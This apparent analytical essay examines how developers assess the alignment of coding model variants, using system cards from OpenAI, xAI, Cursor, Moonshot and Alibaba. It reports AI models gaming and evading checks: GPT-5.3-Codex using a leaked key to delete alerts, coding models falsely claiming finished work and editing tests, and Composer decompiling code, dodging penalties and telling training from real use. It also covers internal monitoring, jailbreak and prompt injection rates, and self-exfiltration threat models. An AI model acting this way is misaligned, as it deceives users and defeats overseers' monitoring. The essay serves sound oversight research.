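The cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes a simulated attack in which the model had to avoid triggering too many alerts. It triggered too many, learned about them and could not finish. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this, the model kept trying similar workarounds without success, and also tried to reverse engineer the logging program.

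In another exercise, the model was supposed to recover a password by breaking a faulty encryption system. It instead found the password in traffic to a logging service in the test's own infrastructure. After OpenAI fixed that oversight too, the model found the intended weakness.

OpenAI presents both episodes as signs of skill. That's reasonable, since the model's task was to attack a network, and a real attacker would delete alerts. But the model also reached its goal by exploiting mistakes in the test, much as a coding model gets a passing score by exploiting a weak grader. The card has no test of whether the model does the same when a user has asked it to fix a bug and a security control is in the way, which would be useful to know when assessing its alignment.

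However, Irregular reported that when GPT-5.3-Codex stopped before solving a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. This hinders a hacking test, but openly giving up is roughly what OpenAI had tried to teach codex-1 to do.

It's unclear how much of codex-1's honesty training carried through to the later models, because none of the four later Codex documents includes the test of whether a model admits failure. Mowshowitz quotes one programmer, Christopher Ehrlich, who found that GPT-5.3-Codex, like all other models, "will still lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass. We can't tell from one user's complaint how common this is, but OpenAI could address the question by reporting a later model's score on the test, which it has had since May 2025.

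### OpenAI's inference from internal monitoring

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex is well aligned comes mainly from monitoring its employees' use of the model. OpenAI had begun monitoring internally deployed models five months earlier. The monitoring system grew out of work on detecting deception in models' reasoning before the release of GPT-5, and by February 2026 it covered all internal Codex use that went through standard harnesses. OpenAI believes the results suggest a low propensity for misalignment.

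This kind of evidence has an advantage over Apollo's because the model is doing actual work, so it has less reason to suspect a test, and because the number of sessions is presumably far larger than any outside evaluator could run. If GPT-5.3-Codex regularly sabotaged code or lied about its results, a competent monitor would probably have detected it.

However, OpenAI published only the conclusion. It did not say how many sessions the system examined, how many it flagged, what those flags turned out to be, or what share of planted misbehavior it catches. Readers need these figures to judge the conclusion. If a monitor catches only half of all incidents, for example, the measured rate of misbehavior will be half the true rate. The system had also monitored earlier models during the five months, so the record for GPT-5.3-Codex itself was presumably shorter. It did not cover any work that employees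 did with nonstandard harnesses.

OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring is asynchronous, reviewing the model's work after the fact, so it can't prevent harm and wouldn't be an adequate safeguard for internal use. Critics dispute whether OpenAI's own framework allowed it to go ahead without stronger safeguards.

A month later, OpenAI published estimated rates of several kinds of deceptive behavior for GPT-5.4, rather than only a conclusion. To get these estimates, it took deidentified conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. None of the five Codex documents has anything similar for coding sessions.

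### What was tested, and where the results appeared

The table lists the published tests of honesty, deception, sabotage and destructive behavior for each Codex model. It leaves out refusal tests and general capability tests.

| Model | What was tested | Tester | Checkpoint | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | Admitting that a task can't be done | OpenAI | Before and after honesty training | Its own addendum |
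| GPT-5-Codex | Destructive actions | OpenAI | Not stated | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Deception, scheming, sabotage ability | Apollo | Locked | Its own card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Reward hacking, sandbagging, three harmful scenarios | METR | Mostly final, some early | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Destructive actions | OpenAI | Not stated | Its own card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Destructive actions | OpenAI | Not stated | Its own addendum |
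| GPT-5.2-Codex | Covert action, sabotage ability | Apollo | Not stated | GPT-5.3-Codex card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Preserving a user's work in long tasks | OpenAI | Latest version as of March 2026 | GPT-5.4 card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Covert action, sandbagging, sabotage ability | Apollo | Near-final | Its own card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Signs of misalignment in internal use | OpenAI | Not stated | Its own card, without figures |
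| GPT-5.3-Codex | Destructive actions | OpenAI | Not stated | Its own card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Preserving a user's work in long tasks, asking for confirmation | OpenAI | Latest version as of March 2026 | GPT-5.4 card |

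## What other developers publish about the alignment of their coding models

Developers other than OpenAI have published little about the alignment of their coding models. xAI released a model card that includes a test for dishonesty, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, studied its own model's cheating. Alibaba and Moonshot have mainly published coding scores.

| Model | Developer | Safety document | Tests of honesty, deception or sabotage | Evidence on cheating |
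|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | Model card | One test of dishonesty | None found |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Alibaba | None found | None found | Manual inspection of training rollouts, no rate |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot | None found | None found | None found |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | None found | None found | Two examples from training, and a benchmark with the known fixes sealed off |

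A company listed as "None found" may still have run tests and kept the results private. The comparison does not cover Mistral's Devstral models.

### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

xAI pretrained Grok Code Fast 1, from August 2025, separately on a coding-focused mixture of data, so it isn't strictly a coding variant and had no base release whose test results xAI could reuse. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company ran most of the tests it had used for its general model, Grok 4, because people could also use the new model as a general chatbot. xAI dropped the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy. Leaving out sycophancy is odd for a coding model, because programmers need to be told when their plan is bad.

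The model answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's refusal test, even when the tester tried to jailbreak it. But on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, it contradicted its own beliefs on 71.9% of questions. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for one of xAI's general models, gives the same perfect refusal score but a dishonesty rate of 47%. Comparing only refusals would therefore miss a difference of about 25 points in honesty. The gap can't be attributed to coding training alone, because the models also differ in other ways.

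xAI suggests that its safety training may be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every request that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. If so, the training behind the perfect refusal score also made the model readier to lie when a prompt pushed it to. Such a model might lie much less to a programmer who wants the truth. xAI ran MASK without a coding harness, so the result doesn't show how often the model misreports its work in a repository.

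xAI concluded that the MASK result of 71.9% raised no serious concerns, because it intended the model for coding and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. Earlier in the same model card, xAI said it ran the tests because the model might be put to general use. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that 71.9% is above the 50% limit in the safety framework xAI had published the week before.

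The card also includes a result more directly relevant to coding. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can divert an agent to a malicious task, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, even with xAI's safety instructions in the prompt. xAI nevertheless describes the model as robust to such attacks. With that success rate, the description is hard to justify for a coding agent, which regularly reads bug reports and packages written by strangers.

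### Alibaba's and Moonshot's open-weight models

Alibaba's Qwen team has disclosed more about cheating during training than most developers have. Those disclosures cover how the team kept the model from earning rewards by cheating, but not how the finished model behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat. The README published with the code has headings for use cases but none for safety.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) compares the coding model with Kimi K2.6, the general model it is based on, on six benchmarks, all of which measure ability. On the company's own coding benchmark, for instance, the score rose from 50.9 to 62.0. Moonshot AI also says that K2.7 Code follows instructions more reliably over long contexts, which would be relevant to alignment, but gives no separate figure for this. Mehta and colleagues, who trained K2.7 Code further, also tested only its coding.

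Moonshot AI recommends K2.6 for writing, analysis and conversation, but its coding product automatically sends requests to K2.6 when the user turns thinking off. A programmer may therefore use the coding variant in one session and K2.6, its base release, in the next, and might not know that the model has changed. Any difference in honesty between the two models would affect these users.

Outsiders can measure such differences more easily in Moonshot's and Qwen's models than in OpenAI's early Codex models, because Moonshot has released K2.7 Code's weights and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* announces open weights for both a base and an instruction-tuned version. Developers can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded, so researchers can still test these models years later. However, the Qwen base version hasn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so comparing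 it with the finished model would measure the effect of much more than the coding stage.

The clearest recent outside tests of Moonshot's models are of Kimi K3, a general model rather than a coding variant. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, measured its hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers misalignment and honesty as well as capabilities. It tests K3 both on Moonshot's own service and on another company's servers, where the model ran without reasoning and without the provider's filter. Testing both is sensible for an open-weight model because the company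 that serves it decides which safeguards to apply.

### Composer and its borrowed base

Cursor does the extra training for Composer, but the base model comes from another company. Willison reported that when the first Composer came out, a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether it was built on an outside model. Customers therefore couldn't look up the base model's safety results, even if some existed. For Composer 2, Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Kimi K2.5 was the base and that Cursor had authorized access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Moonshot was responding to reports that had identified the base model.

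The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor chose its base model. The team tested candidates' programming knowledge, their ability to track changing state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently they would run. The report doesn't list alignment among the criteria.

Cursor then continued K2.5's pretraining on mostly code, added a short round of supervised training on coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that updated all of the model's weights. Composer 2 probably differs from K2.5 more than it would have after reinforcement learning alone, so evidence about K2.5 is a weaker guide to Composer 2.

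Independent experiments by Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that K2.5 starts out reasonably well behaved but can become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code. How much Composer 2 changed depends on training data that only Cursor has seen.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained the base model for Composer 2, which Cursor then trained further. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether Composer 2 deceives its users or sabotages their work. Cursor could fairly easily test both models for honesty in its own harness, where it has already compared their coding. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real sessions, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

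Cursor has separate evaluations for how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, and whether it edits files when the user has only asked a question. The last evaluation comes close to testing whether the model does only what it is allowed to do. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no scores for these evaluations.

### What Composer does when the answer is within reach

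For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two ways the model avoided doing the work as intended. On one task it reverse-engineered a leftover type-checking cache to recover the signature of a deleted function, and on another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents but doesn't say how common this behavior was.

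A later Cursor study, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, does report numbers. It compares models' scores on repair tasks from public projects in two set-ups. In the open one, a model could search the web and the project's history, where the published fix might be. In the sealed one, Cursor removed the history and blocked network access except to approved package registries.

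| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | SWE-bench Multilingual, open | SWE-bench Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | – | – | 79.0% | 75.2% |

Composer's score on SWE-bench Pro fell 20.7 points, the largest drop in the study. If sealing the environment only removed access to the fixes, at least 28% (20.7 / 74.7) of Composer's original successes depended on that access.

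Composer's true rate of copying could be much higher than its drop in score, as the results for Opus show. An automated auditor read 731 Opus transcripts and judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones, or about 55% of all the tasks. Sealing the environment lowered Opus's score by only 14 points, so Opus could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Jain gives no audit figure for Composer.

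The sealed set-up may also have blocked legitimate research. Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Still, the finding is more credible because Cursor published a result that reflects badly on its own product and says it doesn't treat Composer's open score as reliable.

The published results don't include Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer. Composer may have inherited the habit from K2.5 or learned it in Cursor's training. Running K2.5 in both set-ups would help to settle this.

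### A new checkpoint every five hours

Even a thorough assessment of Composer could go out of date quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the updated model on tests including CursorBench, and releases it. METR took ten days to get from its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to a preliminary report. Cursor could release up to 48 checkpoints of Composer in that time.

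Composer learned two cheats from this live training. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. The second cheat would have been especially hard to spot from a single conversation, since asking a question before a risky edit is usually good behavior.

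Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice bad work. Users do notice obvious failures, but they typically responded within an hour of an edit, so a hidden fault or a false claim that nobody checks could still earn a good reward. An honesty test in the five-hour cycle would address this better than a coding benchmark does.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated training environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulated one to get more reward. Cursor therefore makes its training environments as close to the product as possible. An outside tester without access to the same infrastructure would find it much harder to build a test that the model mistakes for real work.

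### One general model, assessed once

xAI now includes coding training in its general model instead of making a separate variant. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning on coding, office work and engineering design, and supplemental training on anonymized data from Cursor users. The resulting model is the default in xAI's coding agent, and xAI also offers it for office software. Unless the card states otherwise, its test results are for the final deployed model.

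Anthropic appears to take a similar approach, since its coding tool runs general Claude models and its study of cheating used coding environments from its production training. This comparison does not cover how Anthropic and Google assess those general models.

When a developer releases a single model instead of a separate coding version, its tests are run after the coding training, so readers don't have to guess whether earlier results still apply. But the tests still have to cover coding work. xAI reports six coding benchmarks for Grok 4.6 and two tests of what it calls behaviors, one for honesty and one for sycophancy. Neither behavior test checks whether the model falsely claims to have finished work, and the model card gives no rate for cheating or sabotage. One internal benchmark tests whether Grok can diagnose reward hacking in other models' training runs, but not whether Grok itself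 cheats.

Grok 4.6 was dishonest on 1.90% of questions adapted from MASK, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9%, because xAI no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The increase from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 would be statistically significant if xAI asked each model more than about 640 questions, but the card doesn't give the number. Outsiders also can't tell whether coding training caused the increase, because Grok 4.6 had longer supplemental training than its predecessor as well as reinforcement learning in several fields, and there is no public version without the coding part.

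A low score may also partly reflect training on situations similar to the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that xAI uses a language model to judge undesirable behavior during training and lowers the reward accordingly, sometimes in environments designed to provoke that behavior. If xAI still does this and some of those environments resemble MASK, Grok's honesty on the test may not carry over to a long coding session.

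According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and Cursor's next model will have no open-source base and will also work beyond coding. Cursor is training it with xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI. These companies, now under common ownership, could test the model at every stage of training, but outsiders will have no public base model to compare it with, as they do for Composer 2.5.

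## Whether intended use for coding justifies a narrower assessment

xAI accepted a 71.9% dishonesty rate in Grok Code Fast 1 partly because it intended the model for coding. OpenAI has reasoned in much the same way about weak results from its Codex models. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. The developer offers the model only for coding, so people will use it only for coding.
2. Conversational safety tests measure harms that arise in general chat.
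3. Poor results on those tests therefore don't show that the model will do much harm.
4. So the developer can release the model with weaker results, or run fewer tests.

This argument is sensible but limited. Its first premise is a factual claim about customers, and even if that claim is true, the conclusion applies only to tests of harms that arise in chat.

### How OpenAI has used the argument

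In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it neither intended nor expected people to use GPT-5-Codex in general-purpose chat applications. It still tested the model's refusals and found little decline that would need to be excused by its intended use. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into producing forbidden content, GPT-5-Codex scored the same as its base release or at most 0.006 lower.

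Two months later, OpenAI said it didn't believe that conversational tests reflected the real-world risk of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding-focused model, and added a promise that the model "will not be deployed by OpenAI in any such context." This time the model did poorly in one category, mental health, which covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It avoided disallowed content in only 51.9% of these conversations, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. It equaled or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in the other 12 categories. OpenAI described the results as generally on par or better and didn't mention the exception.

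The table shows some of these scores alongside those that OpenAI published a month later for GPT-5.2-Codex. Higher is better.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November card | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, December card | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.684 | 0.519 | 0.597 | 0.896 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.917 | 0.826 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.944 |
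| Self-harm instructions | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
| Erotic content | 0.895 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.908 |
| Illicit requests | 0.860 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's mental health and emotional reliance scores differ between the two cards, while the other ten scores reported in both are identical. OpenAI probably changed those two tests in between.

The rise from 0.597 to 0.896 suggests that coding training doesn't have to make a model bad at these conversations. The August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, a general model, scored 0.251 and 0.944. The mental health score seems to depend mainly on whether OpenAI has trained the model for such conversations.

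GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.933 on jailbreaks, down from 0.967 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the share of attacks that succeeded doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. (The drop would be statistically significant if OpenAI used more than about 310 prompts per model.) OpenAI called this acceptable, and its only stated reason was that it didn't expect anyone to use the model in conversational products. It also compared GPT-5.2-Codex only with the previous Codex model on these tests, so readers can't tell how much the variant differed from GPT-5.2.

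For GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, OpenAI kept the sentence about real-world risk but dropped the promise from the main text. A footnote mark now follows that sentence, so the promise survives in a footnote at most. OpenAI then describes the model as "not intended for conversational use" and refers readers to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card for an explanation. But a statement of intended use is weaker than a promise, and a November card about a different model can't establish how people use this one. The new card also includes jailbreak testing only for cybersecurity.

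### Who uses the models, and for what

OpenAI promised only that it would not deploy the models in general chat itself, but other companies also offer them. Four days after GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was coming to Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI was also planning to sell the model through its API, which lets developers build it into their own products. The system card describes how customers that serve many end users could label each user's traffic, so that OpenAI could act against one abuser without cutting off the whole product.

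Any paying developer can now use the model through the API. OpenAI's catalog page, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as optimized for agentic coding in Codex or similar environments, but that is advice about where it works best. The University of Florida's *GPT-5.3-Codex* page, for people who use the model through the university's service, gives a sample request that tells the model it is a helpful assistant and asks for a haiku about an alligator. The university may well use the same sample for every model it offers, so this is poor evidence of what people there ask, but it illustrates that a customer can turn the coding variant into a chatbot with a few lines of code.

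People also talk to the model inside Codex. OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex to answer questions about a user's source code and discuss it with them, and made the model available through the ChatGPT mobile app. OpenAI encouraged users of GPT-5.3-Codex to ask questions and discuss approaches while the model worked, and Altman advertised a choice between a "pragmatic" and a "friendly" personality.

Most use is probably still coding, since anyone with a ChatGPT subscription also has a general model, and few people would open a coding agent for companionship. But when the total number of sessions is very large, even a small share of non-coding sessions can mean many conversations, and if the failure rate doubles, the number of risky conversations has to halve to keep the harm the same. OpenAI already runs a classifier on GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to detect anything related to cybersecurity, and it could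 use a similar one to estimate how much of the traffic is unrelated to software.

The argument is weakest for jailbreaks. Ordinary users in a mental health crisis will usually be talking to ChatGPT, but someone attempting a jailbreak can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so the developer's intentions offer little protection. Attackers may not need much time, either. OpenAI reports that UK AISI spent about ten hours building a single-message jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests.

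### Training that reaches well beyond code

Training a coding model on other subjects, such as medicine, makes other uses more attractive and makes it less plausible that customers will stick to coding. This weakens the argument for a narrower assessment but doesn't refute it by itself, because a model trained on medicine does no medical harm if people only ever ask it to fix bugs.

OpenAI trained the reasoning model behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on medicine and computer use as well as technical work. GPT-5.3-Codex is broader still. It scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex and about 72% for people. OpenAI promoted it for slide decks, spreadsheets, user research and editing copy, and described it as a step toward "a single, general-purpose agent." This marketing makes it hard to treat the model's use outside coding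 as negligible.

OpenAI doesn't rely on intended use when the possible harm is severe. It treated all three of these models as High risk in biology and chemistry and gave them the safeguards it uses for its general models. That was wise, since GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest of the models OpenAI compared on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

A coding variant and its base release also differed sharply on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge relevant to creating biological threats. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. OpenAI mentions this only to explain why the general model's score looked low. The rate was 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and below 4% for every model on OpenAI's other tests of this kind, so the gap may be specific to this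 set of questions. The coding stage may not have caused it, either. Still, a developer would have been wrong to assume that the base release's caution on these questions, which are unrelated to programming, had carried over to the coding variant.

### Tests a developer can reasonably drop

A coding model's intended use is a good reason to do less testing of how it handles requests for erotic fiction or users who treat it as a companion. Failures in these areas mostly affect people who came to the model for conversation, and a developer can estimate how many there are by checking its traffic.

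It is less clear whether the assessment can leave out mental health. A coding agent is unlikely to be anyone's main confidant, but a person in a manic episode might well spend several nights building software with one. A model that encourages delusions in chat might also encourage them in a coding project. A few tests set in long coding sessions would probably be more informative than tests set in chat.

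There is also a case for running some chat tests even if nobody chats with the model. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's conversational harm tests a bit out of place for a coding model but still useful, because a substantial decline would be worth knowing about. He thought GPT-5.3-Codex had declined slightly, but within an acceptable range.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a sharp drop in alignment in conversation could be a symptom of a wider change in the model, whatever its effect on chat users. However, Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved well in ordinary conversation but often misbehaved when the prompt looked like code. Chat tests are therefore an easy way to detect possible problems, but passing them doesn't show that a coding model is safe.

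### Risks that coding makes larger

Intended use for coding is, however, a reason to test more for sabotage, destructive acts and dishonesty about the model's work. A coding agent that wrongly concludes a folder should be deleted has the tools to delete it and may do so before anyone reads its explanation, whereas a chatbot can only recommend the deletion.

Long unsupervised runs make this problem worse. OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex build two games over millions of tokens to show what it could do, using preselected generic prompts such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". Nobody has to understand the code during such a run. If the model hides a bug and claims to have fixed it, the next prompt won't reveal that the bug is still there.

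The risk is greatest inside AI companies, where coding models help build their successors. OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test and evaluation results. Staff presumably checked much of this work. But if an early version misreported a test result and nobody noticed, the error could become part of the evidence for releasing the finished model. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a model inclined to sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company's control could plausibly succeed if it had strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such inclinations, and Apollo's tests found low but nonzero rates of deception.

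Even some refusal tests belong in this group. Writing an attack program is a coding task, so requests for help with hacking are well within the model's intended use. OpenAI compared how often GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking followed its cybersecurity policy:

| Test requests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | Violations by the coding variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | 96.6% | 92.1% | 2.3 times as many |
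| Synthetic | 99.3% | 93.9% | 8.7 times as many |

OpenAI described the coding variant as slightly below the general model. That is fair as a description of the percentages, but it understates the difference in violations. The gaps would be statistically significant with more than about 200 requests per model in the first test and 85 in the second, numbers that OpenAI could easily have exceeded.

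### The case for OpenAI's approach

OpenAI can reply that, besides discounting tests, it replaced them with others. For codex-1, it wrote a detailed policy on malware and generated training examples from invented prompts, code and project set-ups, including borderline cases where refusing would block legitimate work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every malware request in a set that OpenAI's policy experts had written. OpenAI also built a prompt injection test for the Codex environment, with attacks meant to make the model abandon its task or, for example, give "HACKED!" as its final answer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ignored all of them, and its two predecessors ignored 98%. These tests, together with the one for destructive actions, cover dangers that a chat test would miss.

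This is a good reply for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose card also included outside tests for deception, but it is weaker for later models. The cards for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex have no prompt injection results, although the danger comes mainly from the files and websites a coding agent reads. Perhaps OpenAI stopped because the model had reached a perfect score. That would be a reason to write harder attacks, like those that often succeeded against xAI's coding model.

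OpenAI's other main safeguard is the sandbox, which limits what a badly behaved model can do. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container with no network access by default. On a user's computer, the operating system enforces similar limits, and the model can edit files only in the current project. A model that tries to delete system files or send code to a stranger will usually fail. For harms of this kind, a developer with a strong sandbox can reasonably accept less certainty about how the model tends to behave.

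But the sandbox doesn't protect the project itself. The commands that OpenAI warns about, such as a hard reset of a repository, destroy work in the files the model is allowed to edit. The sandbox also doesn't contain the harm from a false report or a hidden flaw in the code, because the user takes the finished work out of the sandbox and uses it. A flawed program can go on causing harm for years, whereas the harm from a chat product is often in the text itself.

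Users can also loosen the limits. OpenAI originally kept Codex in the cloud offline, then let users choose which sites it could reach, because users wanted it to install packages and do other work that needs a connection. On their own computers, users can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. Irregular used a single option to switch off both the sandbox and the approval requests so that GPT-5.3-Codex could work through Irregular's hacking tests without interruption. A developer that relies on the sandbox to justify less testing should therefore also test the model in the looser settings that users choose.

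OpenAI expects people to catch some of the remaining faults. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch*, it advised developers to keep network access off unless they needed it, and to check logs, tool calls and test results before using the model's code. It also described Codex as an extra reviewer rather than a substitute for human review. Careful reviewers will catch many faults, but reviewing gets harder as runs get longer, and customers are paying in large part for the time they save by not reading everything.

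The last part of the reply is that testing effort is finite. OpenAI released three Codex models in under twelve weeks, from November 2025 to February 2026. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired attackers spent 3,526 hours on one part of its cybersecurity safeguards and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. It would make little sense to spend similar effort testing whether a coding agent writes erotica.

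This is a strong argument for moving effort from chat to coding, but OpenAI's published testing only partly follows it. OpenAI kept publishing conversational refusal scores for every Codex model, even after dismissing them as unrepresentative of real-world risk, but it published its test of whether the model admits failure only for codex-1. Refusal tests probably take little effort to rerun because they already exist, while a good test of deception in a long coding session takes much more work to build. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that its being only for Codex explained some of the omissions from its system card, but that most of the omitted concerns still applied.

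OpenAI has since published much wider testing for a single release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on simulated mental health conversations, general jailbreaks, deception in coding, obeying restrictions, and misbehavior in simulated internal Codex traffic. Wider testing is more feasible now that one model serves both conversation and coding, because OpenAI no longer has to test a separate coding line every month or two. OpenAI also can no longer discount a bad result in conversation on the grounds that the model is only for coding.

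## What company frameworks and laws require for a coding variant

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra much more widely than its Codex models, and seems to have done so mostly by choice. Company frameworks and laws generally call for a new assessment when further training may have given a model more dangerous abilities, but rarely when it may have made the model less honest or more willing to break rules.

### What OpenAI's framework treats as a new model

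OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for preventing severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model opens a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it specifies safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

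OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Its examples include every frontier model the company plans to release, an existing model with significant new features, and an incremental update that proves unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

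A footnote deals with variants most directly. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High, the fine-tuned model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to think its capability has increased significantly. OpenAI reasoned this way when it relied on o3's system card for codex-1.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to repeat tests of dangerous abilities, but not tests of honesty. If coding training doubled the rate at which a model falsely claims to have finished its work, but left its scores in biology, hacking and AI research unchanged, OpenAI would have no reason under the footnote to test the variant again.

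Two of the framework's "research categories," sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI studies the research categories but doesn't track them as closely. If a model sandbags, OpenAI should find a way to measure its full ability or assume a conservative upper bound. If a High model tends to undermine safeguards, for example by hiding vulnerabilities in their code, OpenAI's safeguards have to work despite that. These provisions apply once someone has found a bad disposition, but they don't require OpenAI to look for one in every variant.

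### Safeguards against the model itself

Only a High rating in cybersecurity brings a specific requirement for safeguards against misalignment:

| Category rated High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
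| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

To meet the misalignment requirement, OpenAI has to address every plausible route to severe harm with at least one of five claims:

- the model isn't capable of carrying out the harm autonomously;
- it consistently applies human values and shows very few signs of deception or scheming;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out;
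- people and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them;
- the model lacks the access it would need.

Only the second and third claims depend on the model's dispositions. OpenAI could therefore meet its strictest requirement on misalignment with a strong sandbox and a good monitor, without measuring how often the model deceives anyone. This approach is defensible for severe harms, because good containment works whatever the model's dispositions are. But it does little for a customer, because the requirement covers only OpenAI's own large-scale use, and a false report about a bug fix falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

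*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company. But it argued that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first had to apply the misalignment requirement in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. OpenAI was using the model internally, so the misalignment safeguards appeared to be required.

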